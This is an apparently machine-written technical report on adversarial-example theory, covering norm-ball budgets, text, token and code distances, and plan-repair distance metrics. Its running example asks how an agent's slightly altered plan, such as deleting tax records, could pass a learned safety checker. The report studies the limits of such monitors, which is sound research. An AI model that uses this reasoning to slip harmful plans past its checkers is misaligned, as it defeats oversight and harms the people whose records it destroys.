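# What counts as a small perturbation of a plan: adversarial-example theory in discrete action spaces

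## What does a small perturbation mean in the theory of adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is any program that sorts inputs into classes, such as a neural network that names the animal in a photograph or a filter that accepts or rejects email. The standard illustration, which still opens papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly. When an attacker adds a carefully chosen pattern of noise, too faint for a person to notice, the network labels the picture as something else. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013, and most of the theory since then has dealt with images.

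A small change to an image can make every pixel a little brighter or darker. A plan is a finite sequence of actions chosen to reach a goal, so the smallest change to it is to swap, insert or drop one whole action. Software agents now write plans, and learned classifiers can screen them before anything runs. Since faint noise can make an image classifier mislabel a panda, a slightly altered plan might get past a safety check. Whether that follows depends on what "slightly" means, and researchers who study image classifiers use the word for more than one purpose.

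### The norm ball

To a classifier, an image is a list of n numbers, or a point x in n-dimensional space. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, n is 3,072 (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each), and researchers usually scale each number to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker picks a new point x′ from the norm ball around x, which is the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three ways of measuring the change that the literature widely uses:

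- L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. The attacker may move every pixel, but none of them by more than ε.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes.
- L0 is the number of coordinates that change at all, by whatever amount. (Strictly it is not a norm, but the field treats it as one.)

The most common limit on perturbations of CIFAR-10 images is 8/255 in L∞, about 3% of the range from dark to bright. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses this limit. The same change can be small in one measure and large in another. Changing every coordinate by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.74, but the L0 distance is the maximum possible because all 3,072 coordinates have changed. The choice of measure therefore has to suit the data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*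 (2019) suggests L0 for features that are either on or off, which is sensible because such features can't change by a small amount.

### How tiny changes add up

The best-known account of why such small budgets suffice comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take the simplest classifier, one that computes a score w·x + b from a list of weights w and answers yes when the score is positive. A perturbation δ changes the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Suppose the attacker wants the score to fall and may move each coordinate by at most ε. The best choice is to move every coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight, δᵢ = −ε·sign(wᵢ). Each coordinate then pulls the score down by ε|wᵢ|, and the total fall is

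ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight. The change to each pixel stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the change to the score grows in proportion to n. With n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255 it comes to about 96m. Swinging one average pixel all the way from dark to bright moves the score by m, so noise that nobody can see has the effect of repainting 96 pixels. Random noise of the same strength has nothing like this effect. Its contributions mostly cancel, and if the weights are of similar size the typical change is ε·m·√n, or about 1.7m.

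Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of digit images. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the altered digits easily, since nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank. For deep networks, which are not linear, they used the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input in place of the weights, and moved every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On a large classifier of photographs, an ε of 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the label.

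Growth with n is not enough, because scores may grow with n too. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the shift that exactly reverses a linear score with b = 0, in which every coordinate moves by 2|w·x| / Σ|wᵢ|. This shift is small only when the score is small compared with the sum of the weights' absolute values. The textbook also covers the case where the true labels follow a separate linear rule. Adversarial examples then exist if x has a wider margin under the true rule than under the classifier. Otherwise, a shift large enough to change the classifier's answer may also change the correct answer, in which case the classifier has made no mistake.

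The argument also depends heavily on the L∞ norm. An attacker with an L0 budget of k coordinates, each between 0 and 1, can move the score by at most the sum of the k largest weights. Adding more coordinates helps this attacker only if some of the new weights are among the k largest. The image attack succeeds with a small perturbation because it can change thousands of coordinates slightly, which is impossible with on/off features.

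### Where the explanation stands

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes the linear account as generally accepted by then, but disputes it. It argues that adversarial examples arise when the classifier's boundary tilts so that it runs close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions of the input space, so if linearity were the cause, an image and its adversarial version should usually share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that a network passes from one linear region to another more often along the attack direction than along a random one. I think this weakens linearity as a full explanation of deep networks, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic for linear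 classifiers.

A rival family of explanations starts from concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point lies close to any set that is not too improbable. If the error region, the set of inputs on which the classifier disagrees with the truth, is not too improbable, then nearly every input has an error close by, including nearly every input the classifier gets right. This argument does not depend on weights, gradients or even the use of a neural network. It does require the data to be suitably spread out over the space, which is doubtful for photographs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to a series of resolutions and attacked many networks at each one. Attacks got easier as resolution rose, as the theory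 predicts. But the images of each class also occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space, which contradicts what most of the theorems assume. The paper leaves open whether high-dimensional geometry or the design of the networks is mainly responsible.

There is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples, as both Gorton and Lewis (2025) and Salvatore and colleagues state. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than its internal state has dimensions. In their toy models, changing superposition changes robustness and vice versa, but in a real image network they show only that training for robustness alters superposition. Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10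 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 for real photographs of the class, so almost any image lies near it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets. This is a correlation, and their derivation of a causal link covers only ellipsoids in a toy model.

### What "small" does for images

Every account above takes the norm ball for granted. The ball serves three separate purposes, which is easy to miss with images because a single number, ε, serves all three tolerably well.

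*A small perturbation keeps the true label fixed.* In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker uses to make a classifier give the wrong label. That definition is hard to apply because someone has to supply the true label for each new input. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual workaround, which is to keep the perturbed input x′ within ε of the original x and assume that the label of x still applies. For example, a panda image with 3% noise is assumed to still show a panda, so no one has to label it again.

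The assumption can fail even for images. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. A norm can also overstate a change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that sliding a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most pictures, a large one in every norm. A better distance would always place inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because with such a distance and one labelled example of each class, every new input could be given the label of its nearest example. An attack model needs only a radius within which the label never changes, although a cautious radius excludes many harmless changes.

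Requiring a perturbation to be small limits the attacker. With no limit, the attacker can replace the cat with a dog, the classifier correctly says dog, and we learn nothing about its robustness. The norm ball is a poor model of real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable and could not find a compelling one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a malware writer can rewrite the whole program as long as it still does its damage. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* defends the norm ball on the grounds that a precise limit lets researchers measure and compare defences. I find that persuasive for research on classifiers in general, but much less so for judging whether a particular system is safe.

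The definition of a small perturbation supplies the geometry that arguments about adversarial examples rely on. The linear argument needs coordinates that can each move a little. The concentration argument needs a distance and a probability distribution that is spread out with respect to that distance. A theorem that holds for one distance may be false for another, or true but uninteresting.

### A plan to free disk space

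Suppose an agent must free disk space on a company server. It writes a 20-step plan that includes compressing old logs, emptying a cache and deleting temporary files. Before the plan runs, a learned classifier checks it. The classifier should reject any plan that destroys records the company must keep. Step 14 deletes /data/tmp/2019, a folder of files nobody needs. Now suppose that step deletes /data/tax/2019 instead. The other 19 steps are the same and the new path differs from the old one in two letters, but the new plan destroys the company's tax records.

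If changes are counted in steps, even the smallest possible change can alter the label. A smaller limit would allow no change at all, because no plan lies halfway between deleting the one folder and deleting the other. Large changes can also be harmless. An engineer could rewrite all 20 steps with different commands and leave the server in exactly the same final state.

Limiting the attacker looks no easier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, discuss jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce content its safeguards should block. They observe that with images, the right answer depends on the starting picture, so it made sense to keep the attacker near that picture. Harmful output is harmful whatever prompt the attacker started from, so a ball around a starting prompt has no comparable purpose. The same is true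 for the disk-space checker, because a plan that destroys the tax records is unacceptable whether it began as a nearly identical safe plan or the agent wrote it from scratch.

A useful distance between plans may still exist, but a distance can do one of the three jobs and fail at the others. Counting changed steps is precise enough to prove theorems about, but it doesn't help keep the label fixed. Comparing what two plans do to the server would keep the label fixed much better, though the geometry of such a comparison is far from obvious. The rest of this report is about whether any single distance can do all three jobs for plans.

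### Three definitions of a successful attack

If a small change can alter the truth, it is no longer clear what counts as fooling the checker. Write x for the original plan and x′ for the changed one, h for the checker's verdict and c for the correct verdict. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature, which differ in what they compare h(x′) with:

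- Under prediction change, the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so that the checker's verdict has moved.
- Under corrupted instance, it succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so that the new verdict is wrong for the original plan.
- Under error region, it succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so that the new verdict is wrong for the new plan.

In the table the original plan deletes the temporary folder, and the correct verdict on it is to accept.

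| Changed plan x′ | Verdict on x | Verdict on x′ | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deletes another temporary folder | accept | reject | success | success | success |
| deletes the tax records | accept | reject | success | success | no success |
| deletes the tax records | accept | accept | no success | no success | success |
| deletes another temporary folder | reject | reject | no success | success | success |

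The problem cases are the two middle rows, where the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions give the wrong result. Both count a successful attack when the checker correctly catches the plan that deletes the tax records, and no attack when it approves that plan. Only the error-region definition gets both cases right.

The three definitions nearly coincide for photographs because, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note, good image classifiers are usually right about x and tiny changes almost never change the correct label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition truth proximity and work through a case in which it fails. Inputs are random strings of bits, and the distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. The correct answer is yes when every bit on a certain list is 1, and the classifier applies the same kind of rule with its own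 list. If the classifier's list has k bits, changing its answer takes k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ flips on average, because about half of the listed bits start as 0.

Prediction change can give the same average distance to a successful attack for a perfect classifier and for one with errors close to every input. Suppose the true list and the classifier's list contain the same 20 bits. The classifier is then perfect, so no number of flips can produce an error, but the average distance under prediction change is still just over 10 flips. If the true list has only 2 bits and the classifier's list keeps its 20, the average is unchanged, even though every input is at most 3 flips from one that the classifier gets wrong.

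I think the error-region definition is the right one for plans, because the company cares about what the approved plan does, not whether the checker's verdict changed. The drawback is that someone has to work out c(x′), the true verdict on the changed plan, which is the work that assuming a fixed label was meant to avoid.

Assuming that a small change preserves the right answer can do harm. Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. They then made changes within that limit that altered the digit itself. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and on 12% of those altered by hand, where it did no better than chance. The guarantee held throughout, so the classifier kept giving the old answer after the right answer had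 changed. The result rests on digits because MNIST was the only image task on which anyone had reached strong robustness at the time. The same reasoning applies to the server without any experiment. If a checker is guaranteed to keep its verdict on the temporary-folder plan under any one-step change, and it accepts that plan, it must also accept the one that deletes the tax records.

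## How is distance between two texts or two programs measured, and does it follow meaning?

If distance is measured by counting changed steps, a plan that deletes the tax records is very close to one that deletes temporary files. A better measure would put those two plans far apart and keep harmless rewrites close to the original. Software agents write their plans as text or code, and researchers who attack text and code classifiers have tried many measures, looking for one that follows meaning.

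### Two pairs of sentences

Suppose a classifier reads notes that engineers leave on the server and decides whether each note permits deletion. One note reads "The folder is safe to delete". Inserting one word gives "The folder is not safe to delete", which reverses the correct answer. Another engineer might have written "You can erase this directory without harm", which shares no words with the original but has the same correct answer.

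*Hamming distance* is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. The original note has six words and the others have seven, so we add a blank to the end of the original before comparing them. Inserting "not" shifts every later word by one place, so 4 of the 7 positions differ. The paraphrase differs from the original at all 7. Adding a harmless "Yes" to the start of the note would also change all 7, so Hamming distance is a poor measure when words can be inserted or deleted.

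*Edit distance* is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Counted in words, it is 1 for the reversal and 7 for the paraphrase (six substitutions and an insertion). Counted in characters, it is 4 for the reversal, including the extra space, and at least 13 for the paraphrase, which is 13 characters longer than the original.

*Embedding distance* is measured between lists of numbers that represent the texts, called embeddings. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. The simplest embedding counts how often each word occurs. The original and its reversal share six words, so their similarity is 6/√(6·7), or 0.93. The original and the paraphrase share none, so their similarity is 0.

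Learned embeddings improve on this by giving similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. If "folder" and "directory" share one coordinate, and "delete" and "erase" share another, the paraphrase's similarity rises to 2/√42, or 0.31, but it is still much further from the original than the reversal is. Opposites such as "safe" and "dangerous" also occur in similar contexts, so some attacks use embeddings that researchers have adjusted to push antonyms apart.

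Many attacks add *constraints* that a changed text either meets or fails. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts these constraints into four kinds: the text must keep its meaning, stay grammatical, overlap enough with the original, and look unmodified to a reader.

| Measure | Inserting "not" | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | reversed | unchanged |
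| Hamming distance in words | 4 | 7 |
| Edit distance in words | 1 | 7 |
| Edit distance in characters | 4 | at least 13 |
| Embedding distance from word counts | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Grammatical | pass | pass |
| Looks unmodified | pass | pass |
| Overlap (at most two words edited) | pass | fail |
| Keeps its meaning | fail | pass |

All four distances rank the reversal as the smaller change. Only the constraint on meaning treats both pairs correctly, and applying it requires someone to judge what the sentences mean. Even a change that preserves meaning may change the correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, for which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

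### Characters, words and tokens

The size of an edit also depends on the unit. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens, fragments from a fixed vocabulary, before a language model receives it. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "revolution" and a vocabulary that contains every letter plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The tokeniser normally turns the word into one token, its canonical tokenisation. If a typist drops the "i" and writes "revoluton", the fewest tokens that can spell it are "re", "v", "ol", "u", "t", "o" and "n". The edit distance between the two spellings is 1 in characters and 7 in tokens.

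The same text can also be split into different tokens. With this vocabulary, "revolution" can be tokenised in nine ways, from a single token to ten separate letters. A text of ten such words would have 9¹⁰ tokenisations, about 3.5 billion. Steger and colleagues measure the distance between two tokenisations with a form of edit distance that counts insertions but not deletions. The distance therefore depends on direction. It is 4 from the single token to re, v, ol, ution, but 1 in reverse.

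Retokenising a text cannot change its label, because the text is the same, so if a model's answer goes from right to wrong, the error is the model's. Models handle retokenised English fairly well. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that with random tokenisations, Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 87.7% and OLMo-2 73.1%. With one token per character, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, in the same order.

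Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar test in 27 languages on six benchmarks. For each question, they drew tokenisations at random from all the possible ones and averaged over five draws. The table gives the average relative loss of performance.

| Model | Random tokenisation | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
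| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

English was among the more stable languages, and languages whose words normally break into many tokens lost the most. These models have 8 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems, which may be more robust.

A model's accuracy on random tokenisations is a poor guide to its worst-case accuracy. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on puzzles about the letters inside words, where it reached 94.0% accuracy. Random tokenisations lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points. When a search algorithm chose tokenisations to mislead the model, accuracy fell to 6.1%, although the text of every question was unchanged. Fine-tuning on randomly tokenised text instead raised accuracy under this attack to 69.6%.

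Letter puzzles are an extreme case. An 8-billion-parameter Llama given ten worked examples lost 13.6 points on them under random tokenisation, but only 1.9 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. An attacker who can only type text can't choose the tokenisation, which limits the practical danger. But an attacker who can choose it has billions of inputs to pick from without changing a single character, whereas no attack on an image is possible without changing a pixel.

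### Do small edits to a text keep its label?

Most word-substitution attacks replace words with near-synonyms and assume that the correct label stays the same. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced a well-known one, TextFooler, which replaces the words that matter most to the classifier until its prediction changes. To test the assumption, the paper compared human raters' labels for the original and altered texts. The labels agreed for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of sentence pairs in a logical-inference test, with 100 examples of each.

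Morris and colleagues asked human judges the stricter question of whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Half of TextFooler's outputs had more grammar errors than the original text, according to a grammar checker.

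They then tightened the attack's rules until judges roughly agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. This required a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole sentences, plus a grammar check. Across five datasets, the stricter rules cut the share of inputs on which the attack fooled the classifier from 85–95% to 5–15%.

Most of TextFooler's success therefore came from loose constraints on what counts as a small change. Its reported advantage over GeneticAttack also came from them. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's method did slightly better.

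The two human checks are compatible, because a negative review can lose its original meaning and still be negative. Requiring the same meaning is stricter than requiring the same label, so the low ratings overstate how often the label changed. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) checked the label directly. People who edited texts by hand changed the classifier's prediction about half the time, but independent annotators judged that only 58% of those successful edits kept the intended sentiment. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) tested individual substitutions and found that judges tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning. This was true of every attack it examined, whether or not the judges saw the surrounding words.

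The classifiers in these studies are now obsolete, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The human ratings remain more relevant because they are about the edits, and "motorbike" is not a synonym for "ride" whichever classifier is used.

Researchers also make small edits that are meant to change the correct answer. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues asked specialists, mostly the people who had built the datasets, to edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that would change the correct answer. In one example, changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of two events in an astronaut's career. The specialists did this for ten datasets, and for most of them an edit took one to three minutes.

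Models that did well on the original tests did worse on the edited ones. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and the score on a reading test that involves arithmetic fell from 79.9 to 54.2. People scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edited reviews were still clear to human readers. Contrast sets show that label-changing edits exist near many ordinary texts, but not how common they are, because the specialists searched for them deliberately. Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set as a sample of the inputs within some distance of the original, but they never specify the distance and instead rely on expert judgement, which they found more useful.

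Adjusting the budget doesn't solve the problem. With a large budget, a robust classifier can keep its old answer after the correct one has changed, as the digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee did. Tramèr and colleagues show that a smaller budget brings the opposite error, where the classifier changes its answer although the correct one is the same. If the distance doesn't follow the label, some changes that preserve the label are larger than the smallest change that alters it, and a classifier robust only below that size may get them wrong.

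For the note about the folder, as for the disk-space plan, even a budget of one edit is too large.

Too much robustness can make a network misclassify images whose meaning has changed. Tramèr and colleagues changed about 26 pixels in each image of a digit, enough for most human labellers to see a different digit. An undefended network matched the human label on 80% of the altered images, while a network designed to resist changes to a few pixels matched it on 38%.

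### Programs that look different and behave the same

Programs are easier to compare than sentences because what a program does is more definite than what a sentence means. For example, the line `if age > 30: delete(f)` in a clean-up script deletes a file more than 30 days old. Changing `>` to `<` alters one character but makes the script delete recent files instead. Replacing `age` with `k7` throughout may alter hundreds of characters without changing what the script does.

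Researchers use three main kinds of behaviour-preserving edit:

- *Renaming* gives a variable or function a new name everywhere it occurs. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) renames the most frequently used variable in three ways: with a name that a language model proposes, with "VAR_0", or with a random string of letters and digits.
- *Dead code* adds lines that never run or whose results nothing uses, such as a block under a condition that is always false.
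- *Reordering* swaps statements that do not depend on each other.

Companies apply similar edits to their own software to make it harder to copy. According to *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026), earlier studies found that language models rely on names and memorised patterns in code, which renaming removes.

The ideal distance between programs would be zero exactly when two programs behave the same. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can compute such a distance for all programs. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes and not on how its code looks, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Computes the same thing as program Q" is such a property.

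No algorithm can always tell whether two programs behave the same. Suppose one could, and let Q be a program that prints "done". For any program M and any input w, let P be the program that runs M on w, throws away the output and then prints "done". P behaves like Q exactly when M stops on w, so the algorithm could tell whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

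Rice's theorem allows partial methods. A compiler can rename a variable in a way that is guaranteed to produce an equivalent program, and many pairs of programs can be proved equivalent. But any check that accepts arbitrary pairs will sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

### Attacks that must yield a working program

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines attacks in a way that accounts for this difficulty, with malicious software as its main case. It distinguishes the problem space, which contains programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a classifier takes as input. A feature mapping φ turns a program z into a vector x = φ(z), which might record the operating-system functions that z calls.

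An attacker on images can work out the best change δ to the numbers and apply it directly, because every pixel can move independently. With software there may be no program whose features are x + δ. To add a call to some function, the attacker must also supply valid inputs for it and import the library it belongs to, and those additions have features of their own. If T is the sequence of edits, the new program has features

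φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for the unplanned extras, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, and it may help the attack or spoil it.

An attack in the problem space is a sequence of edits that gets the classifier to give the attacker's chosen label while meeting four constraints:

- *Available transformations.* The attacker can make only certain edits, for example adding code but not removing it.
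- *Preserved semantics.* The new program must still do what the attacker needs it to do.
- *Plausibility.* The program must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- *Robustness to preprocessing.* The edits must survive routine processing, such as a tool that strips out dead code.

This definition has no perturbation budget. The requirement to preserve semantics keeps the label fixed, since malware that does its damage after modification remains malware. The other constraints limit what the attacker can do.

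Program equivalence is undecidable, so Pierazzi and colleagues count two programs as equivalent if they pass the same suite of tests. This criterion misses any difference in behaviour that the tests don't trigger. For example, a clean-up script that deletes the tax records only on 31 December would pass an ordinary test run in October.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the classifier. The converse requires the attacker to have edits that can produce every permitted change to the features. Software generally doesn't meet this condition, though images do, so a feature change that fools the classifier may not correspond to any program.

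### Does a learned measure of behaviour follow behaviour?

A natural response to Rice's theorem is to train a neural network to estimate whether two programs do the same thing. Semantic clone detectors attempt this. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tested such detectors with 13 groups of transformations. An edit that preserves behaviour can't change whether two programs are equivalent, so it wouldn't change a perfect detector's answer.

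One of the detectors was CodeBERT, a language model trained on code. On one dataset, adding redundant code to the programs lowered its F1 score, a measure out of 100 that combines missed matches and false ones, by 74.27 points. Replacing parts of the code with equivalents lowered it by 28.96 points, and reordering lowered it by only 0.12, even though reordering altered 90.36% of the programs. Across 29 evaluations of different detectors, reordering never lowered the score by more than 2.10 points.

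Edits that barely lower the score when made once can also lower it a lot when repeated. On the same dataset, one round of inserting unneeded declarations lowered the score by a median of 1.93 points, and four rounds lowered it by 27.05. Inserting unneeded computations lowered it by about 25 points in each of the first two rounds and by 70.34 after four. Several kinds of edit had almost no effect on a second dataset, so the exact losses depend on the data. Even so, a checker that relied on CodeBERT's estimate of behaviour would place a program padded with useless code far from an equivalent one, a weakness much like the one embeddings were supposed to fix.

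### Replacing the ball with a list of edits

The main fix is to replace the distance measure with a list of edits that preserve the label. For text, the list usually gives each word a set of synonyms, and the attacker may replace any number of words with synonyms from their sets. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five options, including itself, the attacker can choose among 5²⁰ sentences, or about 95 trillion. For code, the list consists of transformations such as renaming variables and inserting dead code. A developer can prove once that a transformation preserves behaviour and then use it on any program to which it applies.

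Such a list fits the label much better than a ball does. It excludes inserting "not" or changing `>` to `<`, but allows a harmless renaming of any length. It also gives researchers a definite set of inputs to defend, which they need for any guarantee of robustness.

However, the list can still allow substitutions that change the meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, point out that "race" and "competition" can be synonyms, but not in a phrase about the whole race of humankind. Small shifts in meaning can also accumulate when an attacker replaces every word. Code transformations avoid this accumulation if each one preserves behaviour exactly, because the whole sequence then preserves it too.

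Even a good synonym list leaves out most changes that preserve meaning, and a real attacker has no reason to keep to the list. For example, "You can erase this directory without harm" is not a word-by-word substitution for the original note, so robustness to synonyms does not guarantee robustness to this paraphrase.

Training a classifier on a list of synonyms can also make it ignore changes that matter, as Tramèr and colleagues found with norm balls. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and made it robust to synonym substitutions, which reduced the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%. But when they replaced a single word with its opposite, which usually changes the correct answer, the model kept its old answer 63% of the time, up from 56% without the robustness training. For RoBERTa, a related model, the rate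 rose from 56% to 67%.

Their remedy adds a second list, of antonyms, and trains the model to keep synonyms close to the original in its internal representation and antonyms far away. With the better of two versions, 34% of antonym attacks and 26% of synonym attacks succeeded against BERT, compared with 57% and 37% after ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered sentences stayed at about 84%. However, training on synonyms alone protects much better against synonym attacks, and the remedy requires someone to list the edits that change the label as well as those that don't.

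The repair also loses most of the geometry, because a list of permissible edits doesn't measure how large each edit is. Counting the edits in the shortest chain from one program to another gives a kind of distance, but the count depends on what the list treats as one edit, since a single transformation may rename one variable or all of them. If no chain connects two programs, this distance is undefined, even if they behave identically.

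## How is distance between two plans measured?

Researchers in automated planning have measured distances between plans for decades, mostly so that they can change a plan without upsetting the people who rely on it. In this branch of AI, a program works out a sequence of actions from a formal description of the world, which lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. A planner can compute every state its plan will pass through, so it can compare two plans by the states they produce as well as by the actions they list.

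### Staying close to an approved plan

Plans often break during execution because the world differs from the planner's model of it. The planner can then replan from scratch or change the old plan just enough to make it work. Kambhampati argued in *Control of Refitting During Plan Reuse* for modifying the old plan as little as possible and keeping the parts that still apply. In *A Theory of Plan Modification* (Kambhampati, 1990), the planner finds those parts by storing an explanation of why the plan is correct. When circumstances change, some of the explanation stops holding, and the planner removes the inconsistencies.

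*Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) measures the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in one but not the other. Repeated actions are counted separately, and order is ignored. The paper compares plan repair with replanning from scratch. Its repair method stayed closer to the old plan and could also find a new one more efficiently.

*Optimally stable plan repair* (Saetti and Scala, 2025) gives the example of an agent that meets an unexpected wall while following a seven-move route to a key. One new route takes six moves. It adds five moves and drops six of the old ones, so its distance from the old route is 11. Another route replaces the first three moves with a four-move detour and then follows the last four moves of the old route. It takes eight moves, but its distance is 7. The longer route may be the better choice if people have already put much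 effort into checking the old one.

Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, introduced the first method guaranteed to find the working plan nearest to an old one. They rewrite the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve it. Reusing an old action has a cost of 0, while adding a new action or dropping an old one has a cost of 1. A plan's total cost then equals its distance from the old plan, so the lowest-cost plan is also the nearest.

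The argument for stability is that someone approved the old plan, so a plan close to it is probably acceptable too. This resembles the usual assumption about images, that a small change doesn't change the right answer. But the planner also checks every candidate against the goal, and uses distance only to choose among those that pass. Suppose a repair deletes the tax records instead of the temporary folder. Its distance from the old plan is just 2, one action dropped and one added. The planner will reject it if the goal includes keeping the tax records, but could accept it if nobody wrote that into the goal.

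Researchers also disagree about what counts as a repair. In *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) compare three algorithms for hierarchical planning, in which a planner breaks tasks into subtasks until only actions remain. Suppose a task breaks down into actions a, b and c, and c becomes impossible after the agent has done a and b. Two of the algorithms try to change as little of the task tree as possible, and may restart the task by another method, giving a, b, a′, b′, c′. The third rejects that plan because no breakdown of the task produces the whole sequence.

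### Actions, causal links and states

A planner that doesn't know what its user prefers can offer several different plans, and it needs a distance to tell how different they are. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, set out three. Write A(p) for the set of actions in plan p. The *action-set distance* is one minus the number of shared actions divided by the number that occur in either plan:

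δ_A(p, p′) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(p′)| / |A(p) ∪ A(p′)|

It is 0 when the plans contain the same actions and 1 when they have none in common.

The *causal-link distance* applies the same formula to causal links. A causal link records that one action makes a fact true and another action needs it. For example, mounting a disk allows a later step to write to it. A dummy action at the start supplies the initial facts and another at the end requires the goal. If C(p) is the set of links in p, the distance is

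δ_CL(p, p′) = 1 − |C(p) ∩ C(p′)| / |C(p) ∪ C(p′)|

The *state-sequence distance* compares the states that the plans pass through. The distance between two states s and s′ is Δ(s, s′) = 1 − |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′|. If the longer plan has k steps and the shorter has k′, then

δ_S(p, p′) = (1/k) · [Δ(s₁, s′₁) + … + Δ(s_k′, s′_k′) + (k − k′)]

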